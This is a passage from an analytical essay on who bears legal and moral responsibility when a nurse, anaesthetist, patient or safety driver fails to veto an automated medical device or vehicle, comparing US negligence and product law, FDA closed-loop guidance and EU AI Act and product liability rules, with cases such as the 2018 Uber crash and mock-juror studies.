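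Such a standard is harder to set for a stimulator, because no finger-prick test can show whether a mood is one's own. Muñoz and colleagues suggest that patients and clinicians discuss in advance when each of them should intervene, and that the patient could name a caregiver to help. A friend at the funeral might notice what the patient can't, but the friend isn't neutral either. Shaw and colleagues describe a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome who felt more normal after stimulation, while her family worried about changes in her political and religious views.

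Suppose a woman whose device treats her depression agrees to see her psychiatrist every month and lets her sister call the clinic if she seems unlike herself. If she does both and still says something hurtful at a funeral, it is hard to say what more she should have done. If she stops going to her appointments because she has never felt better, it is harder for the psychiatrist to judge whether she is at fault, since feeling that way may be the side effect the appointments were meant to catch.

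## What does the law ask of the person, the hospital and the manufacturer?

A woman who stops seeing her psychiatrist may be acting unwisely and still owe nobody compensation. Under the common law of England and the United States, someone who sues over a missed veto usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant had a duty of care, breached it, and so caused an injury of a kind that courts compensate. Manufacturers also face claims over defective products, and regulators set requirements that apply before anyone is hurt.

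### Duty and breach

A professional's duty of care is easy to prove. An anaesthetist owes one to her patient, and the hospital that employs her is normally liable for her negligence as well as for its own failures in staffing, training and equipment. If a patient supervises her own device and injures only herself, courts apply comparative fault, which reduces her compensation if she contributed to the injury.

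To decide whether an anaesthetist breached her duty, a court compares her with a reasonably competent colleague, usually with the help of expert witnesses. New software may have no settled practice to compare her with, so lawyers will turn to the device's manual. If it says to monitor the device continuously, which nobody can do for hours, she has probably failed to follow it in every long operation where she used the device. A court doesn't have to treat the manual as the legal standard, but she will have to explain why she didn't follow it.

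In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that omitting a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the harm multiplied by the harm's probability. Hand's test gives the same result for the earlier intensive-care example, in which about 1 alarm in 2,100 was real. The nurse isn't negligent if she leaves the device running, but she may well be if she skips a 15-second look at the patient's arterial pressure. A jury is unlikely to do this calculation, and it will know, as the nurse did not, that this alarm was real.

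### Would a veto have made a difference?

Causation is often the hardest element to prove, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. In the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a casualty doctor sent a vomiting man home without examining him, and the man died of arsenic poisoning. The doctor had been negligent, but the widow lost because her husband would have died even with prompt treatment. The case is much like Fischer's example of the drowning child, in which sharks would have kept anyone from reaching the child.

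A missed veto adds steps to what a patient must prove. The patient who woke during surgery after an electrode came loose has to show that a competent anaesthetist would have noticed in time, that she would then have taken over the pump, and that the extra propofol would have worked before he felt the surgery. If the chances are 90%, 80% and 65%, each assuming that the earlier steps happened, then every step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is only about 47%. Courts seldom multiply probabilities like this, and a judge who considered each step separately might find for the patient on the same evidence.

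The court may also have to decide what the supervisor herself would have done. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor failed to attend a two-year-old with breathing difficulties, who later suffered severe brain damage. Only a tube in his windpipe would have prevented it, and the doctor said she would not have inserted one even if she had come. The claim failed because responsible medical opinion supported that choice. A nurse who never looked at the screen could similarly argue that she would have left the device running if she had looked. The argument works only if leaving it running would have been reasonable, as it might have been on a ward with hundreds of false alarms.

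English courts don't compensate a patient for losing a less-than-even chance of avoiding an injury, though some American states do. The difference matters when a device fails quickly and even a perfect response would have saved only one patient in three.

The device's records may help either side. The FDA recommends that closed-loop devices log changes of mode, inputs to the screen and the number of times a clinician intervened. Such a log can prove that the anaesthetist didn't touch the device for 12 minutes, but not whether she was watching the patient during that time.

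Damage is usually the simplest element. Physical injury counts, and a recognised psychiatric illness after waking during surgery can count too. A patient who came to no harm normally has no claim, even if she later learns that nobody was watching her ventilator.

### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices deals with many of these problems at the design stage. It is not binding. The word "should" marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer may choose another approach that satisfies the statutes and regulations. However, some of the duties it discusses are legally required. For instance, manufacturers must verify and validate their designs by demonstrating that a device meets its specifications and its users' needs.

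The agency recommends that manufacturers consider what harm could follow at each step of using a device, including harm from foreseeable misuse. It accepts that they won't predict every mistake, because some appear only when people use the device in a real clinic or home. It therefore suggests that clinical studies record how users respond when a fault occurs and the device enters fallback mode.

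If a clinician has to take over a drug pump at that moment, the FDA wants the screen to show her why the pump changed mode, how much drug the patient has had, how his vital signs have changed and how to fix the problem. If she later turns automatic control back on, the pump should prompt her to enter what she gave by hand, so that it can stay within its safety limits. The device should also warn her when it is close to the limit of what it can control, for example because it has been giving the maximum dose for longer than expected without reaching its target. For the patient whose blood pressure stays at 70 while he bleeds internally, a warning at the maximum dose would come late. The FDA also recommends displaying current and past doses, with an alarm if necessary, which could reveal the bleeding sooner.

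The FDA's recommendation on testing is the one most relevant to the veto. If a manufacturer uses labelling to tell users to recognise a dangerous situation and intervene, the agency wants test results showing that relying on them is an adequate way to control the risk. A manufacturer that follows this advice has to show that users with ordinary training notice the problem and respond to it, so adding a stop button isn't enough. The tests can use simulations, but the agency warns that some errors may appear only in actual use. It also wants manufacturers to test for complacency and automation bias. The published eye-movement experiments, whose participants were waiting to give the command, would not meet this standard.

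The FDA also suggests that trainees may need to experience complacency and failed alarms during practice, so that they learn how easily they can miss something. The labelling should explain how the device works, what it does not do, what users should do in each fallback mode, and what their responsibilities are. This is sensible, but it lets the manufacturer define the duties of the person it may later want to blame. The manufacturer can easily add an instruction to monitor continuously, and its lawyers can cite that instruction in court if the user looks away. Test results would help the court judge whether anyone could have followed it.

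The guidance covers some of the hardest cases in less detail. The FDA makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, beyond asking manufacturers to describe how they trained and tested a model and whether the patients in their data resemble those who will use the device. It encourages manufacturers to discuss other machine learning questions with the agency. Parts of the guidance may apply to pacemakers and brain stimulators, but it does not cover the additional questions that implants raise, such as the effects of long-term use.

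Manufacturers influenced the FDA's final guidance. Al-Faruque (2023), in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*, reports that the agency added the gradual drift of a sensor's calibration to its list of risks at GE's request, and sensor failure at Medtronic's request.

### Suing a manufacturer in the United States

An American patient can claim that a device's design was defective, that the manufacturer's warnings were inadequate, or that her particular unit was made incorrectly. In a design case, many courts consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The alternative might be a robotic hand that closes more slowly, or anaesthesia software that maintains a minimum dose whatever the brain-activity reading. A working stop button doesn't necessarily defeat the claim, because a feasible alternative might have protected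 users who predictably fail to press it in time.

In a warning case, the patient argues that the manufacturer didn't disclose a risk it knew or should have known about. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription device can usually meet its duty by warning the doctor, who is supposed to pass on what the patient needs to know. This works well enough for an anaesthesia machine, because the doctor is also the supervisor, but badly for an insulin pump, because the wearer has to respond to alarms and the rule doesn't require the company to warn the wearer. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law recognises a duty to warn patients directly if the manufacturer has reason to know that doctors won't be in a position to reduce the risk. A pump that its wearer supervises at home seems a good example, but states differ in how far they accept such exceptions.

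Some claims fail before a court considers any of this, because federal law prevents states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones (a form of preemption). In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery after his doctor inflated it to a higher pressure than the label allowed. The label also advised against using it in arteries like his. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer under New York law, but the Supreme Court held that federal law barred their claims about the catheter's design and labelling. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding form of review, and a jury could not require a safer design than the one the agency had approved.

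The rule is different for devices that the FDA has only cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing product. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue over a pacemaker that had reached the market this way. Neither case concerned whether somebody should have overruled an automatic device, but together they largely determine whom a patient can sue in such a dispute. The FDA cleared Tandem's Mobi pump, so its users can normally bring state-law claims. Implanted defibrillators and NeuroPace's seizure stimulator needed premarket approval, so their manufacturers can raise the *Riegel* defence if patients sue.

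Such a wearer can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement, such as following the FDA-approved manufacturing process, and state law imposes a matching duty. Ignoring the closed-loop guidance probably wouldn't be enough, because the guidance creates no enforceable duties.

This arrangement fits poorly with the idea that liability should follow control. A person who receives a false shock from a defibrillator cannot veto it, and *Riegel* may protect the company that designed the algorithm. She may have no one to sue, even if the company could have designed the algorithm better. Preemption does not protect doctors and hospitals from negligence claims. If an approved anaesthesia device injures a patient, his lawyer therefore has a strong reason to argue that the anaesthetist should have stopped the device, even if its design contributed more to the injury.

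When a patient does have a claim against the manufacturer, the company can argue that she was partly at fault. Most states reduce her compensation by her share of the blame, and many of them give her nothing if that share reaches about half. A few still bar a negligence claim if she was at fault at all. If she silenced her pump's alarm and went back to sleep, she could therefore lose some or all of her compensation, depending on where she lives.

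### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 regulates oversight more directly. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which can include medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Closed-loop systems normally need this assessment because EU device law puts them in the highest risk class. But the Act doesn't cover every closed-loop system. Its definition of AI requires software to infer how to produce its output, so a controller that only follows rules written by people may fall outside it.

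The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person assigned to the task must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. She must also be able to disregard or reverse what the system does. A stop button or similar procedure must let her halt it "in a safe state", which an ordinary off switch on a ventilator probably would not do.

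These abilities roughly match causal power and epistemic access, two of the conditions for fair blame in Sterz and colleagues' account. A supervisor's self-control is harder to secure through a machine's design, and a warning about automation bias won't keep an anaesthetist alert for hours. The required measures must also be proportionate to the risk and the device's autonomy, so people can still disagree about how many seconds a supervisor needs.

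Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, often a hospital, which the Act calls the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use, and must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that they must monitor the system and suspend its use if a risk arises. A hospital manager who tells one anaesthetist to supervise software in four operating theatres would struggle to show that the anaesthetist had the necessary support.

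Neither article puts a duty on the nurse or anaesthetist personally. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity, so a patient who wears her own pump normally has no duties under Article 26. The Act allows penalties for companies and organisations that break its rules, but an injured patient must seek compensation under other laws.

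These oversight rules don't apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Devices already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole model, so a company that sells one unit of a ventilator in July 2028 can keep selling identical ones after the deadline without meeting Article 14. But systems intended for public authorities, which may include some used in public hospitals, have to comply by 2 August 2030.

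The same amendment narrows the Act's definition of a safety component to exclude software that serves only convenience or automation and does not affect safety. Software whose failure would endanger health still counts, so a company couldn't escape the rules by describing its insulin algorithm as a convenience.

The Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify how. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26. A manufacturer might therefore be able to rely on device law for the design of its stop button, but the hospital would still have to provide a trained person to use it.

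Medical devices could leave this part of the Act. The European Union has already moved machinery, but not medical devices, to a list of products whose AI requirements will come mainly from the rules for their own industry. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend medical device law and the list in the AI Act that includes that law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes the aim as making the device rules the primary framework.

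One provision already in force requires companies and hospitals that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. The 2026 amendment makes clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge, so a hospital might comply by offering a short course that would not prepare a nurse to take over a failing ventilator.

### The EU's new product liability rules

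Compensation will soon be easier to obtain in the European Union. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive. A manufacturer is liable for injury caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless, and software counts as a product. Injury can include medically recognised psychological harm, which would cover a patient who develops post-traumatic stress disorder after waking under anaesthesia.

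A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and any ability to keep learning after sale. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, they must also consider whether it failed to do so. An insulin pump's alarm seems to have that purpose, so a speaker that doesn't sound would count heavily against the manufacturer.

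The directive's recitals, which explain how its rules are meant to be understood, undermine one version of the veto argument. Under the 2024 text published by the Council of the European Union, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes what people do when they lose concentration. A company must therefore expect anaesthetists to look away sometimes, and it can't make a poorly designed anaesthesia device acceptable by telling them never to do so. Under the recitals, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected and harmful behaviour. This closes much of the liability gap that Matthias feared learning machines would create.

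The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but she gets more help than before. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the device fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if the device obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. After August 2028, the lack of a usable stop procedure under Article 14 or of a legally required log could trigger the presumption.

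Patients who would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect, even with the company's documents, need to show only that a defect was likely. The recitals mention innovative medical devices and machine learning as possible reasons for such difficulty. A man whose brain stimulator changed his mood wouldn't have to explain how its algorithm works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence.

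The most important rule for a missed veto is that, under the European Union's directive, a manufacturer's liability to the patient doesn't shrink because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the injury. An anaesthetist's failure to stop a defective device therefore doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The patient's own fault, however, can reduce her compensation or remove it completely. The recitals give the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

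So the same lapse has different consequences depending on who holds the veto. If a father sleeps through his daughter's pump alarm, he appears to be a third party, and her compensation should stay the same. If an adult sleeps through her own alarm, the manufacturer can argue that she was at fault, but the argument should usually fail because sleeping at night isn't negligent. It would be stronger if she had switched the alarm off because it annoyed her.

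A company can't avoid this liability by making users accept responsibility in an app's terms, because the directive forbids any contract that limits an injured person's rights. A patient normally has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to sue expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Someone whose brain stimulator suddenly fails in its eleventh year may therefore have no claim under the directive.

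People who build their own insulin systems get less protection. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that volunteers develop outside a commercial activity, so self-builders can't sue the volunteers under it for a faulty algorithm. They could still sue the maker of a defective commercial sensor.

### One faulty sensor under two legal systems

Suppose a flaw in the sensor's design caused the error in the earlier example, where a woman's sensor reads 90 mg/dL while her true glucose is 250. Her pump cuts her insulin, and she vomits all evening without testing her blood, although the instructions in the leaflet were to test when her symptoms didn't match the screen. She ends up in intensive care, and her lost earnings and medical costs come to 100,000 dollars or euros.

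If she lives in the United States and the FDA had only cleared the sensor, she can sue its manufacturer, but she will probably have to show that a better design was feasible. A claim that the warnings were inadequate would be weak, because the leaflet described the right precaution. If the jury puts 30% of the blame on her for not testing, she gets 70,000 in most states. If the sensor had premarket approval, *Riegel* would probably bar the design claim, and she would get nothing from the manufacturer.

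If the company put her sensor on the EU market in 2027, the court can order it to disclose its test data, and may presume a defect if proving one is excessively difficult. The advice in the leaflet doesn't make the sensor safe. The company can still argue that she was negligent not to test during hours of vomiting. The directive doesn't set the size of the reduction in compensation, but if the court also reduces it by 30%, she receives 70,000, as in most American states.

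In a variation on this example, she is in hospital recovering from surgery and is too drowsy to look after herself. A nurse has agreed to supervise the pump and assumes that the vomiting is a reaction to the anaesthetic. The loss is again 100,000, but the patient has done nothing wrong. Suppose that 60% of the blame falls on the sensor's design and 40% on the nurse, and that the American case is in a state where each defendant pays only its own share.

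| Who failed to test | US, cleared sensor | US, approved sensor | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient (30% at fault) | 70,000 from the manufacturer in most states | Probably nothing | 70,000 from the manufacturer, if the court makes the same reduction |
| The nurse (40% at fault) | 60,000 from the manufacturer and 40,000 from the hospital | At least 40,000 from the hospital | 100,000 from the manufacturer |

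If the sensor was approved, the American patient's best chance of compensation is to prove that the nurse should have tested her blood. The hospital may have to pay more than 40,000, because some states don't let it assign part of the blame to a company the patient can't sue. In Europe, the patient can recover full compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the nurse was at fault. The nurse's conduct matters only if the patient also sues the hospital, or if the manufacturer seeks a contribution from the hospital under national law.

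## Does a veto turn its holder into a scapegoat, and what would prevent that?

If a patient can't sue the manufacturer of a faulty sensor and sues over her nurse's mistake instead, the nurse may take most of the blame for a failure that was mainly the manufacturer's. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) called this kind of outcome a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, although she had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

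Elish doesn't expect this after every accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a certain series of wrong commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. The manufacturer faced many lawsuits, and a newspaper attributed the error to a "Computer Mistake" in a 1986 headline.

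Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could learn of the overdoses only from patients who felt pain. The machine had plainly not done what its designers intended.

A supervisor with a veto has less protection. Her screen shows readings that may look like obvious warnings in hindsight, and the device may have worked as designed. An infusion pump that detects a fault, sounds an alarm and enters fallback mode has met its specification, even if the nurse who takes over has only seconds to work out what the last dose was. An investigator looking for a failure may then blame only the nurse.

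Elish relies on a few well-known accidents and on how the press and official reports described them, so her article can't show how often this happens. She examines public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability.

### Why clinicians are easy to sue

In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about British law. They fear that clinicians will absorb unwanted liability as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. The article's declaration of interests describes Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, as "a potential liability sink".

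They expect patients to sue the clinician because she is the easiest to sue. Proving that a product was defective requires expensive experts, while a negligence claim against a doctor needs less evidence, and her decision comes last in the chain of causes. Her employer can also afford to pay. But to hold the employer liable, the patient must first show that a particular employee was at fault, so the clinician is the one found at fault even though the hospital pays. She could try to recover some of the money from the software company, unless its contract excludes this.

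In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith (2024) also think courts would probably hold clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by defective software. The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of wrongdoing, has given the same warning, according to Developments Today's *AI in Healthcare Raises Liability Concerns*.

Lawton and colleagues mainly discuss software that recommends a treatment for the clinician to accept or replace. They would prefer the software to predict the effects of different treatments and leave the choice to the clinician and patient. That solution doesn't work for closed-loop devices, because a pump is no longer closed-loop if somebody has to choose each dose.

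The product claim may be easier with a pump, though, because a pump is hardware. British product liability law dates from 1987 and seems not to cover software supplied without hardware. A patient could still struggle if a later software update caused the harm, because the law judges a product as it was when the company supplied it.

### The safety driver in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software and take over in an emergency, so she could veto the software by braking or steering.

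According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay braking by one second in such an emergency, to allow for a false alarm and give the operator a chance to take control. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, because that system's radar might have interfered with the test equipment.

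Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez looked up about one second before the impact. Her lawyers said instead that she had been looking at a messaging program on a work phone while a television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

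Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the court. Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee.

Vasquez seems to meet the conditions for fair blame. The brake worked, nothing blocked her view of Herzberg, and the NTSB found no problem with her experience or her knowledge of the system. On the NTSB's account, she also chose to watch a video, unlike a driver whose mind wanders on a dull road.

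But she wasn't the only one at fault. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and found that Uber had done too little to guard against it. Uber's supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cameras pointed at its operators. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Earlier in the trip, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where Herzberg later died.

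A scapegoat can therefore be someone who deserves some of the blame and gets nearly all of it. This may well be the more common problem with medical devices. Suppose an anaesthetist is reading her phone when an electrode comes loose, and the manufacturer knew that a loose electrode makes patients look more deeply unconscious than they are. She is at fault, but the manufacturer shouldn't be able to use her lapse to divert attention from its own.

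The NTSB says that it does not assign blame, but it named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors. A hospital investigation that ranks causes this way may also seem to assign blame, even if the investigators don't intend to.

### How mock jurors judge clinicians

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reports that people blame these drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. The closest evidence about clinicians comes from radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases, including one in which a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's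 brain.

Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case description didn't mention AI. Half did when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found the bleeding but the radiologist had disagreed.

Part of that increase is reasonable, because a warned radiologist has a better chance of getting the diagnosis right. But the participants knew that the warning was correct, and the radiologist did not. Participants were more lenient when the researchers told them how often the AI made mistakes. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, support for the patient fell from a half to a third once participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. A jury judging the nurse who ignored the one real alarm in about 2,100 should therefore hear about the false alarms too.

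The same team then varied whether the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it as abnormal, or twice, before and after. In both versions, the radiologist wrongly saw no bleeding and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports the results, which *Nature Health* published in March 2026. Among 282 mock jurors, nearly 75% thought the radiologist who read the scan once had breached the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice.

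The second reading made no difference to this patient, yet it made the radiologist look much more careful. An extra reading could catch some mistakes in other cases, so rewarding it makes sense. But a hospital could get the same legal benefit from a routine that does nothing for patients. If nurses had to tap "patient checked" after every alarm, the log would look impressive in court, even though many of them would be tapping without looking within a month.

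One of the researchers, Grayson Baird, says these biases give radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI, because anyone who disagrees and turns out to be wrong will have it used against them. The same incentive could discourage vetoes, since a nurse who stops a pump that was working properly has also overruled a machine that was right. If jurors treated her as they treated the radiologist, she would be safer from blame if she left the pump alone until an alarm sounded and stopped it whenever one did, though neither habit would necessarily be good for her patients.

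These participants read short summaries, heard no expert witnesses and didn't deliberate. A radiologist can also re-examine a scan, but a nurse can't go back to the moment before a dose. Radiologists disagree about who will be liable. The review *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents foresaw the radiologist taking legal responsibility for harm from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

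### How supervisors judge themselves

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather or a broken camera. After an alert, the participant took control, saw six possible actions, and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group.

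In the first nine rounds, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. Participants then rated how much they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could select two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about it. But in the first nine rounds they had made the fastest and most accurate decisions. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt or how accurate they were.

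The safest design in the experiment was the one that weakened people's sense of responsibility. Cutting the options from six to two preserved that sense but didn't measurably improve decisions. These results are awkward for anyone who wants both a safe automated system and a supervisor who feels responsible for it.

But the simulated AI was perfectly accurate, which makes the restrictive design look better than it would with an AI that made mistakes. As long as the one remaining action was right, a participant could go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time. If the software had removed the right action, the participant couldn't have corrected the mistake. An insulin pump that let its wearer do nothing except approve its doses would be only about as safe as its algorithm.

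The ratings also measure how people judged themselves, not how they deserved to be judged. Nobody could have prevented the tenth crash, but participants with six options felt more responsible for it than those with one, presumably because they had made a choice.

A company could exploit this by leaving a useless option on the screen. The supervisor would feel that she had made a choice and might accept the blame when it went wrong. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. The researchers think this was probably because doing nothing couldn't solve the problem.

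Undeserved guilt can do lasting damage to hospital staff. Lawton and colleagues describe clinicians as possible "second victims" of an accident, who may develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, or die by suicide. Clinicians often feel responsible when the fault lies with the organisation. A veto that couldn't have worked may add to this guilt, since a nurse can spend years wondering whether she should have pressed the button sooner.

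### Keeping a record

The data recorder proposed by Clausen and colleagues could clear a supervisor whom others had assumed to be careless. It could show, for example, that a woman had looked sideways to stop her robotic hand and that the software had missed the signal.

Clausen and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that continuous surveillance invades the user's privacy and is arguably discriminatory. Nobody records the brain activity of people who don't need a brain-computer interface, even when they cause an accident.

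As a compromise, the device could overwrite its recordings unless somebody uses the veto or an accident happens. A robotic hand might need to keep only the last few minutes. An insulin pump would need at least several hours, because low blood sugar at 3 a.m. can result from a dose at midnight. For a brain stimulator that slowly changes a person's mood, even a month might be too short, and that would already give the manufacturer a lot of brain recordings.

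The camera in Uber's car recorded where Vasquez was looking, and after Herzberg's death investigators used the footage to reconstruct what she had been doing. Regular reviews of the footage could have caught operators using their phones before anyone was hurt. Recordings that people check only after an accident will tend to provide evidence against the supervisor, particularly if they capture her actions in more detail than the software's. With a medical device, the patient and the clinician should be able to see the data too, or the company will be free to choose which parts to mention.

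### More than one layer of oversight

The person holding the veto doesn't have to be the only safeguard. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects the system as it runs, from two slower kinds. In systemic oversight, developers or managers look for patterns across many cases and change the system, the training or the way people work. In compliance oversight, someone such as a hospital compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts.

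Suppose a hospital uses the anaesthesia software with the loose-electrode problem. An anaesthetist notices that the patient is waking and takes over. A hospital engineer sees that the same thing has happened in six operations this month and asks the manufacturer for a better warning. The compliance officer checks whether the manufacturer has responded and has the authority to suspend the software if it hasn't. If instead a seventh patient wakes up because nobody read the reports from the first six operations, that patient's anaesthetist shouldn't bear most of the blame.

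But the slower layers usually can't help the first patient, because it takes several incidents to reveal a pattern. When a robotic hand is closing on someone's fingers, only the user or someone standing next to her can stop it. Extra layers can also leave everyone assuming that somebody else is handling a problem, as two parents might when an alarm goes off at night. Each task needs a named person with enough time to do it, and ideally a deadline for replying to a report.

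Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A hospital could create a moral crumple zone in any of these layers, for instance by making a compliance officer answerable for software she has no power to suspend.

### Who should pay?

The law could make the manufacturer or the hospital liable by default. The patient would have to show that the device had injured her, and the company or hospital would pay without a dispute about whether the supervisor should have used the veto. European product law already partly does this for defective devices.

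It would also give manufacturers a better reason to fix their products. Suppose a company has sold 10,000 insulin pumps with an alarm that is too quiet to wake some users. Louder speakers would cost 40 dollars a pump, or 400,000 dollars, and would prevent 20 injuries costing 50,000 dollars each. If the company has to pay the full million dollars for the injuries, replacing the speakers is cheaper. If courts put 70% of the blame on users for sleeping through the alarm, the company pays at most 300,000 dollars and saves money by leaving the speakers alone. In American states that give nothing to a person who is mostly at fault, the company would pay nothing.

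Default liability also has drawbacks. Companies may raise prices, or stop selling a device that helps most of its users. A company that has to pay for users' mistakes may also remove some of their controls, which would make the device safer for careless users but worse for patients who know better than the algorithm. And a hospital that has to pay for every missed fault may respond by disciplining staff. Lawton and colleagues suggest that negligence law might work better if it focused on the hospital's system rather than the individual clinician, which would remove the need to find an employee at fault before compensating the patient.

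No-fault compensation goes further. A fund pays everyone whose injury qualifies, without requiring proof that a person was careless or a product was defective. New Zealand has run a general no-fault scheme for accidental injuries since 1974 and, in return, largely bars injured people from suing for compensation. In *Accidental injustice*, Lawton and colleagues call for law reform to consider risk pooling, a narrower arrangement in which clinicians and software companies would share the cost of harm from AI through insurance, contributing according to the calculated risk.

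A compensation fund would suit a patient whose injury is nobody's fault, such as the one whose anaesthetist had her first seizure during the operation. But everyone may stop looking for the cause once the money has arrived. If all manufacturers pay the same contribution, a company with a bad alarm has little reason to improve it. Charging companies according to their injury records would help, although a new device has no record, and a company with few sales may look safe or dangerous by chance. The fund would also have to investigate accidents and publish its findings, because a family may want to know what happened as much as it wants the money.

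### Volunteering to answer for the harm

People sometimes accept responsibility that nobody could fairly impose on them. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would expect him to feel worse than a bystander, and we would think less of him if he quickly got over it. Similarly, a nurse might visit the family of a patient she couldn't have saved, tell them what happened and say she is sorry.

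This does her credit only while it is voluntary. Once her hospital expects it, she is taking the blame on its behalf. A promise to answer for harm is worth more from someone with power over the device. Before a hospital starts using automated anaesthesia, for example, its medical director could publicly promise to explain any injury, pay for the patient's care and suspend the software if necessary. The family would then have someone to turn to even if nobody had done anything wrong.

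The director can sign such an undertaking without understanding how the software works or when it is likely to fail. If she has no engineers to advise her and no budget, she may become another scapegoat. Lawyers might also advise her against promising anything that a court could treat as an admission, although in England and Wales an apology isn't by itself an admission of negligence.

### The case for keeping someone accountable

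These remedies all move some of the burden away from the person at the bedside, but there are reasons to leave part of it there. Someone who expects to answer for a missed fault has a reason to pay attention. Vasquez might have watched the road if she had expected anyone at Uber to look at the footage.

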